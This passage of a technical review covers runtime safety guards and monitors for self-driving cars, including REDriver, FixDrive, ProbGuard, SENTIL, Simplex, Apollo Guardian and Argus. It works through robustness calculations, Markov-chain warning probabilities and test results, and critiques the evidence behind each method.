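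Chinese law prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, with an exception for those turning right without obstructing anyone. For a car that is not turning right, the core of the formula is

□( light is red and distance to stop line < 2 m → ◇[0,3] speed < 0.5 m/s ).

Whenever the light is red and the car is within 2 m of the stop line, the car must slow almost to a stop within 3 seconds. The full version of the rule also uses the distance to the junction and has a separate part for right turns.

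LawBreaker, an earlier tool that searches for situations in which a driving system breaks traffic laws, added the 2 m and 3 s to replace the law's vague wording with something measurable. The resulting formula is not quite the same rule, because it would accept a car that rolled over the line and stopped inside the junction within 3 seconds.

Time limits also let a guard enforce some kinds of progress. "The car moves off within 2 seconds" is a safety property because there is a definite moment at which it fails. Without the time limit, it would not be one. The Chinese rules for green lights include timed requirements of this kind, and these matter a great deal in REDriver's tests.

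### Robustness

Checking only whether a rule's formula is true or false can't show that a violation is close, so REDriver calculates the formula's robustness, which measures how far a trajectory is from breaking the rule. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the highest planned speed is 85 km/h, the robustness is 5. A value of zero or less counts as a violation.

For longer formulas, the calculation combines the values of the parts:

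- "A and B" takes the smaller value, because the weaker part decides whether the whole holds.
- "A or B" takes the larger value.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.
- "At every moment" takes the smallest value over time, and "at some moment" takes the largest.

"If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so the red-light rule holds by a wide margin when the car is far from the stop line, whatever its speed. A car 30.66 m from the line is 28.66 m beyond the 2 m threshold, so the robustness is 28.66.

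### Repairing a plan at a red light

Sun and colleagues work through a plan in which a car approaches a junction 44 m away and Apollo predicts that the light will turn yellow and then red. The last column gives the plan's robustness up to each point.

| Time | Planned position | Planned speed | Distance to stop line | Predicted light | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 7.01 m/s | 44 m | Green | 42 |
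| 2 s | 13.34 m | 6.13 m/s | 30.66 m | Yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 24.83 m | 5.44 m/s | 19.17 m | Yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 35.85 m | 5.09 m/s | 8.15 m | Yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 44.75 m | 3.89 m/s | −0.75 m | Red | 0 |

The plan slows the car, but not enough. After 8 seconds, the car would be 0.75 m past the line and still moving while the light is red.

REDriver intervenes when a plan's robustness falls to a threshold θ, which is 10 in this example. It then looks for the earliest point where the robustness is too low. The robustness is still 17.17 at 4 s, so REDriver repairs the point at 6 s.

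Next, REDriver works out which variable to change. It calculates the gradient of the robustness for each variable, meaning how much the robustness would rise if that variable increased by one unit. The ordinary minimum and maximum are unsuitable for this because they jump abruptly from one part of the formula to another, so REDriver uses a smooth approximation:

max(x₁, …, xₘ) ≈ (1/a) · ln(e^(a·x₁) + … + e^(a·xₘ)), with a = 10.

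At the 6-second point, the gradient is 0.5 for the distance to the stop line, 0.5 for the distance to the junction, and less than one ten-millionth for the speed. REDriver therefore changes the car's position. The size of the change is the missing robustness divided by the gradient:

δ = (θ − robustness) / gradient = (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7 m.

If a change of this size would lower the robustness, for instance by raising a speed that is too low to one that is too high, REDriver keeps halving the change until the robustness rises. Here it doesn't need to halve the change. REDriver moves the planned position at 6 s back from 35.85 m to 28.15 m, which raises the robustness at that point to 13.85. The control module then brakes the car to follow the new position.

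The repair overshoots the threshold because the stop line and the junction are at the same distance in this example. The gradient assigns half the effect to each, but moving the car changes both distances, so 3.85 m would have been enough.

REDriver intervenes here about 8 seconds before the predicted violation. From 44 m away at 7 m/s, the car could stop at the line by braking at less than 0.6 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. An emergency braking system would not enforce this rule because it responds to obstacles, not traffic lights.

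### A repaired point in an unrepaired plan

The example also shows a weakness in REDriver, which changes only the point at 6 s. The plan therefore still has the car past the line on red at 8 s. To get there from the repaired position, the car would have to average 8.3 m/s over the last two seconds, faster than anywhere in the original plan.

This does limited harm because Apollo makes a new plan several times a second. Each repair makes the car brake a little earlier, the next plan starts from the car's new position and speed, and REDriver checks that plan too. But the car's compliance then depends on a series of small corrections, and no proof covers the whole series. Sun and colleagues prove only that each repair raises the smoothed robustness. A repair that raised the robustness from −5 to −3 would meet that guarantee, but the car would still break the law.

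REDriver also treats position, speed and steering as independent numbers, so the car may be physically unable to reach a repaired point. According to the paper, linking these variables properly would require a full model of the car's motion, which would amount to rebuilding the planner.

### Tests at three junctions

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in the LGSVL simulator, using situations that LawBreaker had found in which Apollo usually broke a Chinese traffic law. REDriver enforced seven of the 14 rules and sub-rules, covering traffic lights, lane changes and one of the speed limits. The researchers counted a rule as enforced if the car obeyed it in more than half of the runs, a low bar. At the best threshold for each law, the pass rate rose by 30 to 56 percentage points. They could not test the other seven rules because the simulator lacked the necessary features, such as working fog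 lights.

A more detailed experiment covered the traffic-light law at three junctions, with 100 runs per setting. The table shows how many runs obeyed the law and, in brackets, the share of planned trajectories that REDriver altered. The thresholds are much lower than the threshold of 10 in the worked example.

| Threshold | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction, heavy traffic |
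|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.0 | 73 (5.1%) | 26 (2.5%) | 41 (9.0%) |
| 0.2 | 85 (4.2%) | 85 (2.8%) | 46 (8.9%) |
| 0.6 | 98 (6.1%) | 91 (3.0%) | 55 (8.1%) |
| 0.9 | 99 (7.5%) | 96 (3.6%) | 42 (7.8%) |
| 1.0 | 80 (17.3%) | 35 (42.6%) | 43 (52.1%) |
| 1.2 | 81 (16.8%) | 24 (41.2%) | 39 (52.0%) |

The large improvements at the double-lined and single-direction junctions came mostly from making Apollo less cautious rather than safer. Apollo had failed there because it stopped at green lights when it had room to cross. REDriver got it to cross, and the average journey at the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. This is useful because most of the guards described so far can only hold a car back, and it shows that enforcing a rule doesn't have to slow the car down. But these results are little evidence of how well REDriver would stop a car that was about to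 do something dangerous.

At the T-junction, REDriver passed 55 of 100 runs with the best of 13 thresholds, compared with 45 of 100 for Apollo alone. That difference could be chance, given the number of runs and the choice of the best threshold. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to Apollo's stop commands, which override the planned trajectory. Apollo sometimes issued one in the heavy traffic there, so REDriver's repairs had no effect in some runs. Giving stop commands priority is sensible because they exist to prevent crashes in urgent situations, but it means that REDriver cannot correct a mistaken stop command.

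REDriver's checks took 1.5 to 2.3 ms per plan on average, about 4% to 6% of the time Apollo needed to produce the plan, and never more than 12 ms. Like a shield, REDriver is designed to change as little as possible, and its repairs moved the planned position by less than 1 m on average.

### The cost of excess caution

At a threshold of 0, REDriver repairs the plan only once it breaks the rule, which is sometimes too late. Thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 give similar results, with at least 93 passes at the double-lined junction and at least 88 at the single-direction junction.

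Performance then collapsed between 0.9 and 1.0. Passes at the single-direction junction fell from 96 to 35, while the share of altered trajectories rose from about 4% to 43%. REDriver was repairing plans that had nothing wrong with them, and the repairs made the car break the law.

Sun and colleagues note that many valid trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1. This is probably because of how the formula scores traffic-light colours. REDriver codes yellow as 0, green as 1 and red as 2, and subtracts the codes to measure distance from red, so green is 1 away and yellow is 2 away. A car that legally crosses the stop line on green therefore scores 1 for the red-light rule. REDriver leaves this crossing alone at a threshold of 0.9 but tries to repair it at 1.0.

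Robustness has no fixed unit. It can be a distance in metres, a speed or a difference between colour codes, depending on which part of the formula decides the result, so a threshold that gives a reasonable margin for one law can be meaningless for another. Engineers could rescale each signal so that equal values meant roughly equal danger, but they would then have to choose the scales as well as the threshold.

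The researchers set the range of thresholds from preliminary runs of the same scenarios they used in the tests. Results changed little between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, which suggests that the threshold would not need very precise tuning for a new junction. But nobody has shown that a threshold chosen at one set of junctions works at others, and a developer would need that evidence before using the guard on the road.

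### Dependence on perception and prediction

REDriver assumes that the sensor data are accurate. All guards that rely on the driving system's list of objects share this weakness, but it matters more for a guard that can make the car move. If perception misses a cyclist, a guard that only brakes leaves the car no worse off, but one that enforces progress at green lights could send the car forward when the planner was correctly holding it back. A separate check on perception would help. *AutoAgent0*, for example, compares camera and lidar data to find missed and spurious objects before it verifies a trajectory.

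REDriver also relies on Apollo's predictions of what other road users will do. To test how much this matters, several of the same researchers ran REDriver on a newer version of Apollo in eight situations, 20 times each (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, *FIXDRIVE*). The last column of the table is for FixDrive, the new method the paper proposes.

| Situation | Apollo passes | REDriver passes | FixDrive suggestions that worked |
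|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right into the path of oncoming or crossing traffic | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Turns left at a stop sign without yielding | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Enters a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Approaches a junction blocked by a traffic jam | 0% | 0% | 50% |
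| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

REDriver did well when the rule concerned the car's own speed or a traffic light, but it failed every time in the two situations that ended in a collision. In the right-turn case, Apollo predicted that the other vehicle would not get in its way and decided not to yield. REDriver evaluated the plan using the same prediction, so the plan looked safe and REDriver did not repair it. A method that assumed the worst about the other vehicle, as fail-safe planning does, would not have depended on that prediction.

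### FixDrive: changing the driving strategy afterwards

FixDrive works from the recording of a drive after it has broken a rule. It uses robustness to pick out two moments, the violation and the near miss before it. It sends images of both to GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that can interpret pictures, together with the broken rule, the weather and Apollo's current settings. The model returns a short program in μDrive, a language for rules about driving behaviour, and Apollo applies the program on later drives. One program set Apollo's following distance to 10 m and its yielding distance to 15 m whenever a vehicle was less than 10 m ahead.

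Apollo passed 100% of the runs in all eight situations when it used a successful program. However, the researchers generated 20 suggestions for each situation, tested them in that same situation and counted only the ones that worked, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. The method also depends on choosing a useful near-miss moment. The researchers tried seven robustness thresholds for choosing it, and only one led to a working repair in every situation.

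The $0.08 per violation in the paper's title covers only one suggestion. When only 15% of suggestions work, developers would need about seven on average, which is still very cheap at roughly $0.50, but they would have to test each one in a simulator. Analyzing each recording took less than 15 minutes.

A better test is whether the repairs help or harm ordinary driving. Sun and colleagues applied the 22 programs from the eight situations to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. Completed journeys rose from 244 to 253, and accidents fell from 9 to 8. In the remaining accidents, other road users ran into the car, often from behind after it had stopped. The programs caused no obvious new problems, but one fewer accident is too small a change to show that they made the car safer.

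FixDrive cannot replace a runtime guard, because it can repair a failure only after the failure has happened at least once, in a simulator or on the road. But *AgentSpec* (2025), which enforces written rules on AI agents while they run, reuses FixDrive's rules to stop a self-driving car from breaking traffic laws.

### Repairs that the car can follow

*REDriver* left open whether a repaired plan is drivable and whether it really obeys the law. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, address both questions. Their method also expresses traffic laws in STL, but it replaces the whole end of the trajectory instead of moving a single point:

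1. It finds when the plan would first break a rule.
2. A logic solver picks a part of the rule that the car could satisfy instead. For a stop sign, this might be "stay behind the line".
3. It estimates the latest moment at which the car could still comply, by testing manoeuvres such as full braking, accelerating and steering.
4. From that moment on, it computes where the car could go without breaking the rule, and plans a smooth trajectory inside that area.
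5. It checks the finished trajectory and uses it only if it obeys the rule.

In one recorded scenario, the plan would have crossed a stop line after 3.0 s, and the method kept the original plan for the first 2.4 s before branching off. REDriver, by contrast, repairs the earliest point that looks doubtful. Branching late avoids unnecessary changes but leaves less margin if a prediction is wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 150 scenarios from recorded German traffic in which a vehicle had broken a rule. It found a legal trajectory in 98.9% of the stop-line cases and 75.0% of the right-of-way cases. Two methods that planned a new trajectory from scratch succeeded in 67% to 70% of the stop-line cases and 32% to 33% of the right-of-way cases. In some of the failures, the recording began too late for any legal option to exist. The researchers recommend falling back on a fail-safe trajectory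 in such cases.

The extra checks take time. A repair took 114 ms on average, compared with about 2 ms for REDriver's plan check, though the two were measured on different computers and with different rules. The method has also run on a real Volkswagen van whose planner ignored stop lines. With the repairs, the van stopped just before the line. It waited about 5 seconds instead of the required 3 because its computer was overloaded and slow to update the plan.

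### Learning when to repair

A guard can also learn when to intervene, so that engineers don't have to choose a threshold for every rule by hand. *ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on simulated drives, some of which had ended in a collision. The network estimates how dangerous the situation is and chooses how hard to brake. The researchers tested it with two driving systems, Roach and Pylot. For each system, they used 200 drives that had ended in a collision and 200 that had not. Both systems received perfect perception data.

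| Guard | Collisions prevented, Roach / Pylot | Good drives that became collisions, Roach / Pylot |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes to speed | 27.0% / 16.5% | 6.5% / 2.5% |
| Emergency braking in unfamiliar situations | 56.5% / 34.5% | 7.5% / 4.5% |
| Rule based on time to collision | 58.0% / 42.0% | 3.0% / 1.5% |
| *ADReFT* | 90.5% / 78.5% | 5.5% / 2.5% |

The learned guard prevented far more collisions than the others in a comparison that did not include REDriver. Tests of this kind can overstate how well a guard works, because many simulated collisions depend on exact timing and even a random change of speed can prevent them. In the comparison's random baseline, such changes prevented collisions in 27% of the cases for Roach. The REDriver experiments had no such baseline.

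The last column matters more than it appears to, because half of the test drives were collisions. If only one drive in 100 would end in a collision without the guard, then at the rates for Roach, the learned guard would prevent 0.9 collisions in every 100 drives and cause more than five. The good drives in the test came from deliberately difficult scenarios, so the guard should cause fewer collisions in ordinary traffic, but it would have to cause far fewer to do more good than harm.

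Guards also do harm by blocking manoeuvres that would have been safe. *CARVE* (2026) describes a repair layer that checks whether a vetoed manoeuvre would become acceptable if one road user made a small, reasonable adjustment. The layer does this without predicting what other road users will do. In replays of recorded traffic, it restored most of the wrongly vetoed manoeuvres that human drivers had completed safely, and it still rejected the unsafe ones in a stress test.

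The most direct way to avoid needless repairs is to ask whether the driving system would have coped by itself. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, divide situations into three groups. In some, the original driving model will stay safe if left alone. In others it will eventually crash, but a correction can still bring the car back to a situation that the model can handle. In the rest, no correction can do so. Their method adds a correction to the model's output only in the recoverable group:

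new output = original output + g × correction,

where g is 1 while the car is recovering and 0 otherwise. Once the car is back in a situation that the model can handle, g returns to 0 and the original model drives exactly as before.

In 1,708 simulated city scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48% while largely preserving the model's driving performance. In theory, the corrected model always brings the car back from a recoverable situation, but neural networks estimate which group each situation belongs to, and a wrong estimate can leave the guard switched off when it is needed.

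## ProbGuard: predicting violations from recorded driving

Guan and Li's method estimates whether the driving system would cope without intervention. ProbGuard, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, makes a similar estimate by counting the outcomes of earlier drives. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard was designed mainly for agents run by large language models, and was tested on the Apollo driving system and on simulated household robots.

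### From recorded drives to a probability

ProbGuard reduces each moment of a drive to a few true-or-false facts taken from the rule it monitors. For a left turn across traffic, these might be "a vehicle with right of way is ahead" and "the car is moving". Each combination of true and false values is a state, so n facts give at most 2ⁿ states. ProbGuard then counts how often recorded drives went from each state to each of the others.

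Suppose developers record 30 left turns, of which 20 end safely and 10 in a collision. The car is moving throughout. In the state Clear nobody is in its way, and in the state Conflict an oncoming vehicle has priority. The recordings give these counts:

| From | To Clear | To Conflict | To Finished | To Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Conflict | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing by the row totals turns the counts into probabilities. Let p be the probability of finishing without a collision from Clear, and q the same probability from Conflict. Then

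p = 0.6p + 0.2q + 0.2

q = 0.5p

which gives p = 2/3 and q = 1/3.

ProbGuard raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold triggers alarms earlier. In this example, a threshold of 0.3 would trigger no alarm before the collision. A threshold of 0.5 would trigger one when the car entered Conflict, and 0.7 would trigger one at the start of every drive, including the 20 that ended safely.

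ProbGuard also adds 1 to the count of every possible transition, so that an event missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero. This matters for rare states. If a state has two possible successors, one of them a collision, and appears ten times without leading to the collision, the chain still gives the collision a 1 in 12 chance.

### Deadlines as countdowns

Many traffic rules set a deadline, such as "stop within 10 seconds", but a Markov chain's transitions depend only on its current state, which does not normally include the time elapsed. The 2025 version of ProbGuard could not handle such rules. The revision adds a countdown to the state, so that "moving, 7 seconds left" and "moving, 2 seconds left" are different states. The countdown ends if the car stops in time; otherwise, the chain enters a violation state that it cannot leave.

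Suppose a car that must stop has a one in five chance of doing so in any given second. With k seconds left, the probability that it will meet the deadline is

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 89% with 10 seconds left, 67% with 5, 49% with 3 and 20% with 1. A threshold of 0.7 would give an alarm 5 seconds before the deadline, a threshold of 0.5 would give one 3 seconds before, and a threshold of 0.3 only 1 second before.

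A real car braking at 6 m/s² from 20 m/s, by contrast, will almost certainly still be moving after one second and will have stopped after four. If the chain's only fact about speed is whether the car is moving, it cannot distinguish a car braking hard from one ignoring the light. Developers could add facts such as "speed below 10 m/s", but each one can double the number of states the recordings have to cover.

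### Warning times in seven scenarios

The developers tested ProbGuard on seven simulated scenarios in which Apollo breaks a traffic law or crashes, with 30 recorded drives for each. They compared its average warning time with that of REDriver, which raises an alarm when a planned trajectory comes too close to breaking a rule. The table gives the times in seconds for three thresholds of each method.

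| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard, 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | REDriver, 0.4 / 0.8 / 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 / 15.84 / 15.84 | 0 / 0 / 15.84 |
| 2. Traffic light | 13.41 / 13.41 / 13.41 | 0 / 0 / 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 / 1.76 / 23.87 | 0.38 / 0.58 / 0.77 |
| 4. Traffic light | 0.01 / 0.01 / 15.15 | 0 / 0 / 3.53 |
| 5. Traffic light | 6.22 / 9.33 / 21.06 | 4.08 / 5.04 / 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 / 23.02 / 38.66 | 0.58 / 1.18 / 1.71 |
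| 7. Blocked junction | 0.77 / 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.21 / 0.77 / 0.77 |

ProbGuard warned before every violation, but some warnings came too late to use. At a threshold of 0.3, three of the seven average warning times were under a second. In scenario 3, the warning came 0.34 s before the collision, less than the 0.5 s that the car in the earlier stopping example takes to begin slowing.

Warning times differed greatly between the two collision scenarios. In scenario 6, even the lowest threshold gave 12.57 s of warning, ample time to stop. In scenario 3, a useful warning required a higher threshold, which brings more false alarms. The developers report no false alarms at the setting whose longest warning was 15.84 s, which matches the threshold of 0.3 in the table.

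With each method at its highest threshold, ProbGuard gave longer warning than REDriver in five scenarios and equal warning in two. The developers did not set the two methods to the same false-alarm rate, which weakens this evidence for ProbGuard. REDriver's threshold of 1.2 is also in the range where Sun and colleagues found that REDriver altered many valid plans and performed badly. REDriver predicts only as far as the end of the planned trajectory, whereas ProbGuard's probability covers the rest of the drive.

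### A risky scenario or a risky moment

ProbGuard's longest warnings may reflect how often a scenario ends badly more than any danger at that moment. The 2025 version lists some of the collision probabilities that the chain produced for scenario 3, a left turn in which the car may fail to yield:

| State | Probability of an eventual collision | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody with priority ahead, car slower than 0.5 km/h | 47% | 53% |
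| Nobody with priority ahead, car faster than 0.5 km/h | 42% | 58% |
| Vehicle with priority ahead, car faster than 0.5 km/h | 57% | 43% |

At a threshold of 0.7, all three states trigger an alarm, so the alarm probably came on near the start of the drive. The 23.87 s of warning is then roughly how long the car drove before it crashed. At 0.5, only the last state triggers an alarm, and the warning time falls to 1.76 s. The chain gives a car moving with nobody in its way a 58% chance of finishing safely, so most alarms in that state at the 0.7 threshold would be false.

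Surprisingly, an almost stationary car with a clear road is five percentage points more likely to crash than a moving one. The developers suggest that hidden objects may be the reason, and that driving on confidently when the road is clear may reduce the risk. A simpler explanation is that the stationary car still has the whole turn ahead of it. With so few drives, the difference could also be chance. A guard that responded to this alarm by keeping the car stationary would never clear the alarm, so the car would never make the turn.

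ProbGuard can also calculate the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, which separates present danger from the general risk of the scenario. In the worked example, a car in Clear has a one in three chance of a collision over the rest of the drive, but a 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% chance within the next two steps. In Conflict, the chance within two steps is 50%.

ProbGuard learns a separate chain for each test scenario, so using it on the road would require a way to select the right chain. A single chain learned from ordinary traffic would avoid this problem, but nearly all ordinary drives end safely, so the probability of staying safe would be close to 1 in almost every state. Thresholds of 0.3 to 0.7 would then trigger hardly any alarms. A useful threshold would have to be much closer to 1, where the estimate depends on a handful of recorded crashes.

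### How many recordings are enough

Given enough recordings, ProbGuard's estimate is within a chosen error ε of the true probability, with a chosen confidence 1 − δ. This statistical guarantee relies on a result by Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020) in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*. They point out that accurate estimates of each transition do not ensure that the model is accurate about the system's overall behaviour. A small error in one transition can grow as the chain passes through it repeatedly, so the required number of recordings includes a factor B for this amplification.

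For a state whose outcomes split evenly, the requirement is approximately

visits ≥ (1.1·B)² × ln(2s/δ) / (2ε²),

where s is the number of states. With four states, an error of at most 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, this comes to about 300 visits, even if B is only 1. In the worked example, 30 drives produced 20 visits to Conflict, so developers would need roughly 450 drives. Thirty drives cannot meet the requirement for any state that occurs only once or twice in a drive, and those are often the dangerous ones.

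A rougher calculation leads to the same conclusion. If 15 of 30 drives end safely, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 33% to 67%. This interval is nearly as wide as the gap between the lowest and highest thresholds in the experiment.

The guarantee assumes that the driving is a Markov chain over the chosen states. If the outcome also depends on the distance to the oncoming vehicle, and none of the chosen facts records that distance, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how many recorded drives the developers add.

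Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, deal with scarce data by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Their monitor looks a fixed number of steps ahead and calculates the highest risk those ranges allow. They prove that it never underestimates the risk compared with an ideal monitor, provided the true probabilities lie within the ranges. More simulated runs make the ranges narrower.

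In the worked example, 10 collisions in 20 visits to Conflict are compatible with a true collision rate of about 30% to 70%. Assuming 70% lowers the probability of staying safe in Conflict from 33% to 18%, so even a threshold of 0.3 would now trigger an alarm there. This causes more false alarms while data are scarce, which is a sensible direction for a safety monitor to err in, provided its response is mild.

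### Warnings without interventions

The Apollo experiments measured only how far ahead ProbGuard warned of violations. ProbGuard can also pass its alarms to Apollo's planner to steer it towards safer actions, but the developers did not count how many crashes or violations this avoided. On the evidence so far, ProbGuard is a runtime monitor for cars but not yet a proven guard. REDriver gives less advance warning, but Sun and colleagues measured the effect of its repairs.

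ProbGuard did intervene in the household tests, in which a language model controlled a simulated robot. When the risk was high, ProbGuard added a warning to the model's instructions. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, while the robot completed 80% as many tasks as before. Halting the robot instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but left more tasks unfinished. These results don't transfer easily to driving, where halting can itself be dangerous.

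A ProbGuard check takes about 100 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m. This is much slower than REDriver's 2 ms but acceptable for warnings that come several seconds ahead. Because the chain does not change during a drive, the guard can calculate the probabilities for all states beforehand and look them up. In the 2025 version, this cut the time from about 431 ms to between 5 and 28 ms, depending on the number of states.

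### SENTIL: probabilities from sensor error

A monitor can also estimate probabilities without recordings of earlier crashes. *SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes one that starts from the uncertainty in the car's current sensor readings. It checks rules such as "the probability of no collision in the next 10 seconds must be at least 99%". Each rule covers a fixed period, so an alarm applies only to the next few seconds.

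Before the drive, engineers compare sensor readings with true values and fit a model of the errors. During the drive, SENTIL uses this model to generate many possible versions of each reading and calculates the rule's robustness for each one. The share of versions with positive robustness is the estimated probability that the rule holds. For example, suppose the car must stay more than 5 m from an obstacle and a sensor measures 6 m, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A check that uses only the measured distance would pass. SENTIL's check would fail if the rule must hold with 99% probability, because only about 97.7% of the generated distances exceed 5 m.

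The number of samples N needed for an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ is

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. This bounds the sampling error, but an incorrect model of the sensor errors would still make the estimate wrong. Looking 10 seconds ahead also requires a model of how pedestrians and vehicles will move, which Quansah and Bonnah explain much less fully than the sensor errors.

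SENTIL was first run with Apollo on a 15-minute drive in the CARLA simulator. It processed data 500 times a second, with a median delay of 0.64 ms. At a crowded junction, the car was within its lane limits, but the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell to 94% because the pedestrians' movements were uncertain. The resulting alarm triggered an intervention that slowed the car and gave it more room to the side, and the estimate rose back above 99% within 1.8 s. This was one intervention in one simulated drive, and the drive was not repeated without the intervention to test whether the car would have hit anybody.

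Quansah and Bonnah also tested SENTIL on a physical autonomous vehicle, which drove 87 km on public roads in two hours. A Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer costing about $55, checked 60 rules 85 times a second. The slowest of the 612,000 cycles took 11.09 ms, just under the 11.76 ms limit. SENTIL flagged 23 rule violations. Three of these were drops in the probability of avoiding a collision while the vehicle merged into dense traffic.

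The drive is good evidence that cheap hardware can run such a monitor in a real vehicle, but it doesn't show whether the alarms were right, because Quansah and Bonnah report neither a false-alarm rate nor what happened after each alarm. Very small probabilities are much harder to estimate at this speed. To estimate a one-in-ten-million probability of collision, SENTIL took 8.3 s on a data-centre graphics processor with a method designed for rare events, and 4,200 s on a conventional processor with ordinary sampling.

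## Backup controllers and recovery: Simplex, Apollo Guardian and Argus

ProbGuard and SENTIL mostly raise alarms, so another component, in many designs a backup controller, has to act on them. When the backup takes over depends on the switching rule. Its capabilities and the timing of its return of control largely determine how much progress the car loses.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex has three parts: a capable controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simpler backup that they have verified, and a rule for switching between them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) traces it to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on safely upgrading control software while it runs. Engineers could install a new controller, and the backup would take over if the new one misbehaved. The safety argument depends on the backup and the switching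 rule, not on the new controller.

The same backup can act early or late, depending on the rule that triggers it. Suppose the car from the earlier stopping example is heading for a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The backup always brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay, so the car needs 43.3 m to stop.

| Switching rule | Gap when the backup takes over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap falls to the stopping distance plus one second of driving | 63.3 m | Stops 20 m short |
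| Next step would leave the recoverable states | Just over 43.3 m | Stops just short |
| Time to collision falls to 1 s | 20 m | Hits the obstacle at 16.7 m/s |
| Driving software reports a fault | Never, if the software runs normally | Hits the obstacle at 20 m/s |

A rule based on software faults doesn't need the correct obstacle data or the model of the car's motion that a distance-based rule requires, so it takes little computation and is reliable when a process crashes. But it doesn't respond when the software runs without faults and plans a path that leads to a collision.

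It is hard to find a backup that is both simple and safe on the road. Braking in the lane is easy to verify, but it may leave the car inside a junction. Fail-safe trajectory planning solves this by preparing a backup manoeuvre for each situation, but it adds more software that engineers have to trust.

### Apollo Guardian and software faults

Guardian is a small module in Apollo, between the control module and the software that operates the vehicle. *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a Chinese-language guide that quotes the module's code, compares it to an electrical fuse. A separate module called Monitor checks the health of the other software and sends status messages. Every 10 ms, Guardian does one of two things:

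- If the latest status message arrived within the last 2.5 s and does not call for safe mode, Guardian copies the control command to the vehicle unchanged.
- If Monitor has called for safe mode, or has been silent for more than 2.5 s, Guardian discards the command. It releases the throttle, straightens the steering and brakes at 25% by default, or at 50% if Monitor requires an emergency stop.

The code also contains an obstacle check that was meant to choose the harder braking if an ultrasonic sensor failed or detected something within 2.5 m. A temporary change bypasses this check until developers realign the hardware, so nothing Guardian measures on the road currently affects its response. Guardian is a reactive guard against software faults, and it passes on a command to drive into a pedestrian as long as Monitor reports no problem.

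The 2.5 s timeout is long for a moving car. At 20 m/s, the car covers 50 m before Guardian reacts. If full braking gives 9 m/s² and deceleration is proportional to the braking percentage, stopping takes another 89 m at 25% braking or 44 m at 50%. The rest of the driving system may well still work during the timeout, because Monitor's messages can stop simply because Monitor has crashed. In that case these distances matter less, but Guardian stops a car that was driving properly.

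Straightening the wheel is a bigger weakness. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that goes straight for 89 m ends up about 8 m from its lane centre, and one that stops within 44 m ends up about 2 m away. Either is enough to leave a normal lane. A backup that held the last safe steering path would avoid this, but it would rely on software that might be at fault.

The quoted code also does not keep the car in safe mode. Guardian repeats its decision every cycle, so it passes commands through again as soon as healthy status messages return. If the messages were intermittent, the car would alternate between braking and normal driving.

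*HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a fault guard with a wider range of responses, for a full-size autonomous racing car. It covers code that stops running, sensor data that are missing or wrong, and software that runs but produces unsafe behaviour. Each program sends a regular "heartbeat" signal so that the guard can detect crashes. Depending on the fault, the guard switches to a more reliable data source, blocks the unsafe behaviour or stops the car. The race cars can reach 175 mph (78 m/s), and at that speed they would travel almost 200 m during a timeout as long as Guardian's. Switching sources can keep the car driving after a fault that would make Guardian stop it.

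### How Argus takes over and hands back

Argus applies the same architecture to hazards on the road. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a guard for end-to-end driving models. The guard passes each planned trajectory through a "takeover gate" before the car follows it.

A monitor first builds a map of the surroundings from the car's cameras. It then predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next 3 s. For vehicles it assumes that the present steering and acceleration continue, and for pedestrians that they keep their speed and direction. It enlarges the predicted outline of each vehicle over time, up to double size for other vehicles, because errors accumulate. The monitor looks for three hazards:

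- **Collision:** the outlines overlap, and the predicted collision is no later than the one predicted a frame earlier. If the driving system is already steering away, the predicted collision moves later or disappears, and the monitor does not count it.
- **Missed stop signal:** the car is about to cross the area in front of a stop sign or red light without coming to a halt.
- **Stalling:** the car has almost stopped somewhere that no signal requires it to.

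The gate takes over only after repeated bad predictions. It keeps the last five results for collisions and for stop signals, and takes over when the number of hazards reaches four. For stalling, it takes over only when every result in a separate buffer is positive. While the backup drives, the monitor keeps checking the trajectories that the driving system would have followed. The driving system gets control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard, or one second of simulated driving.

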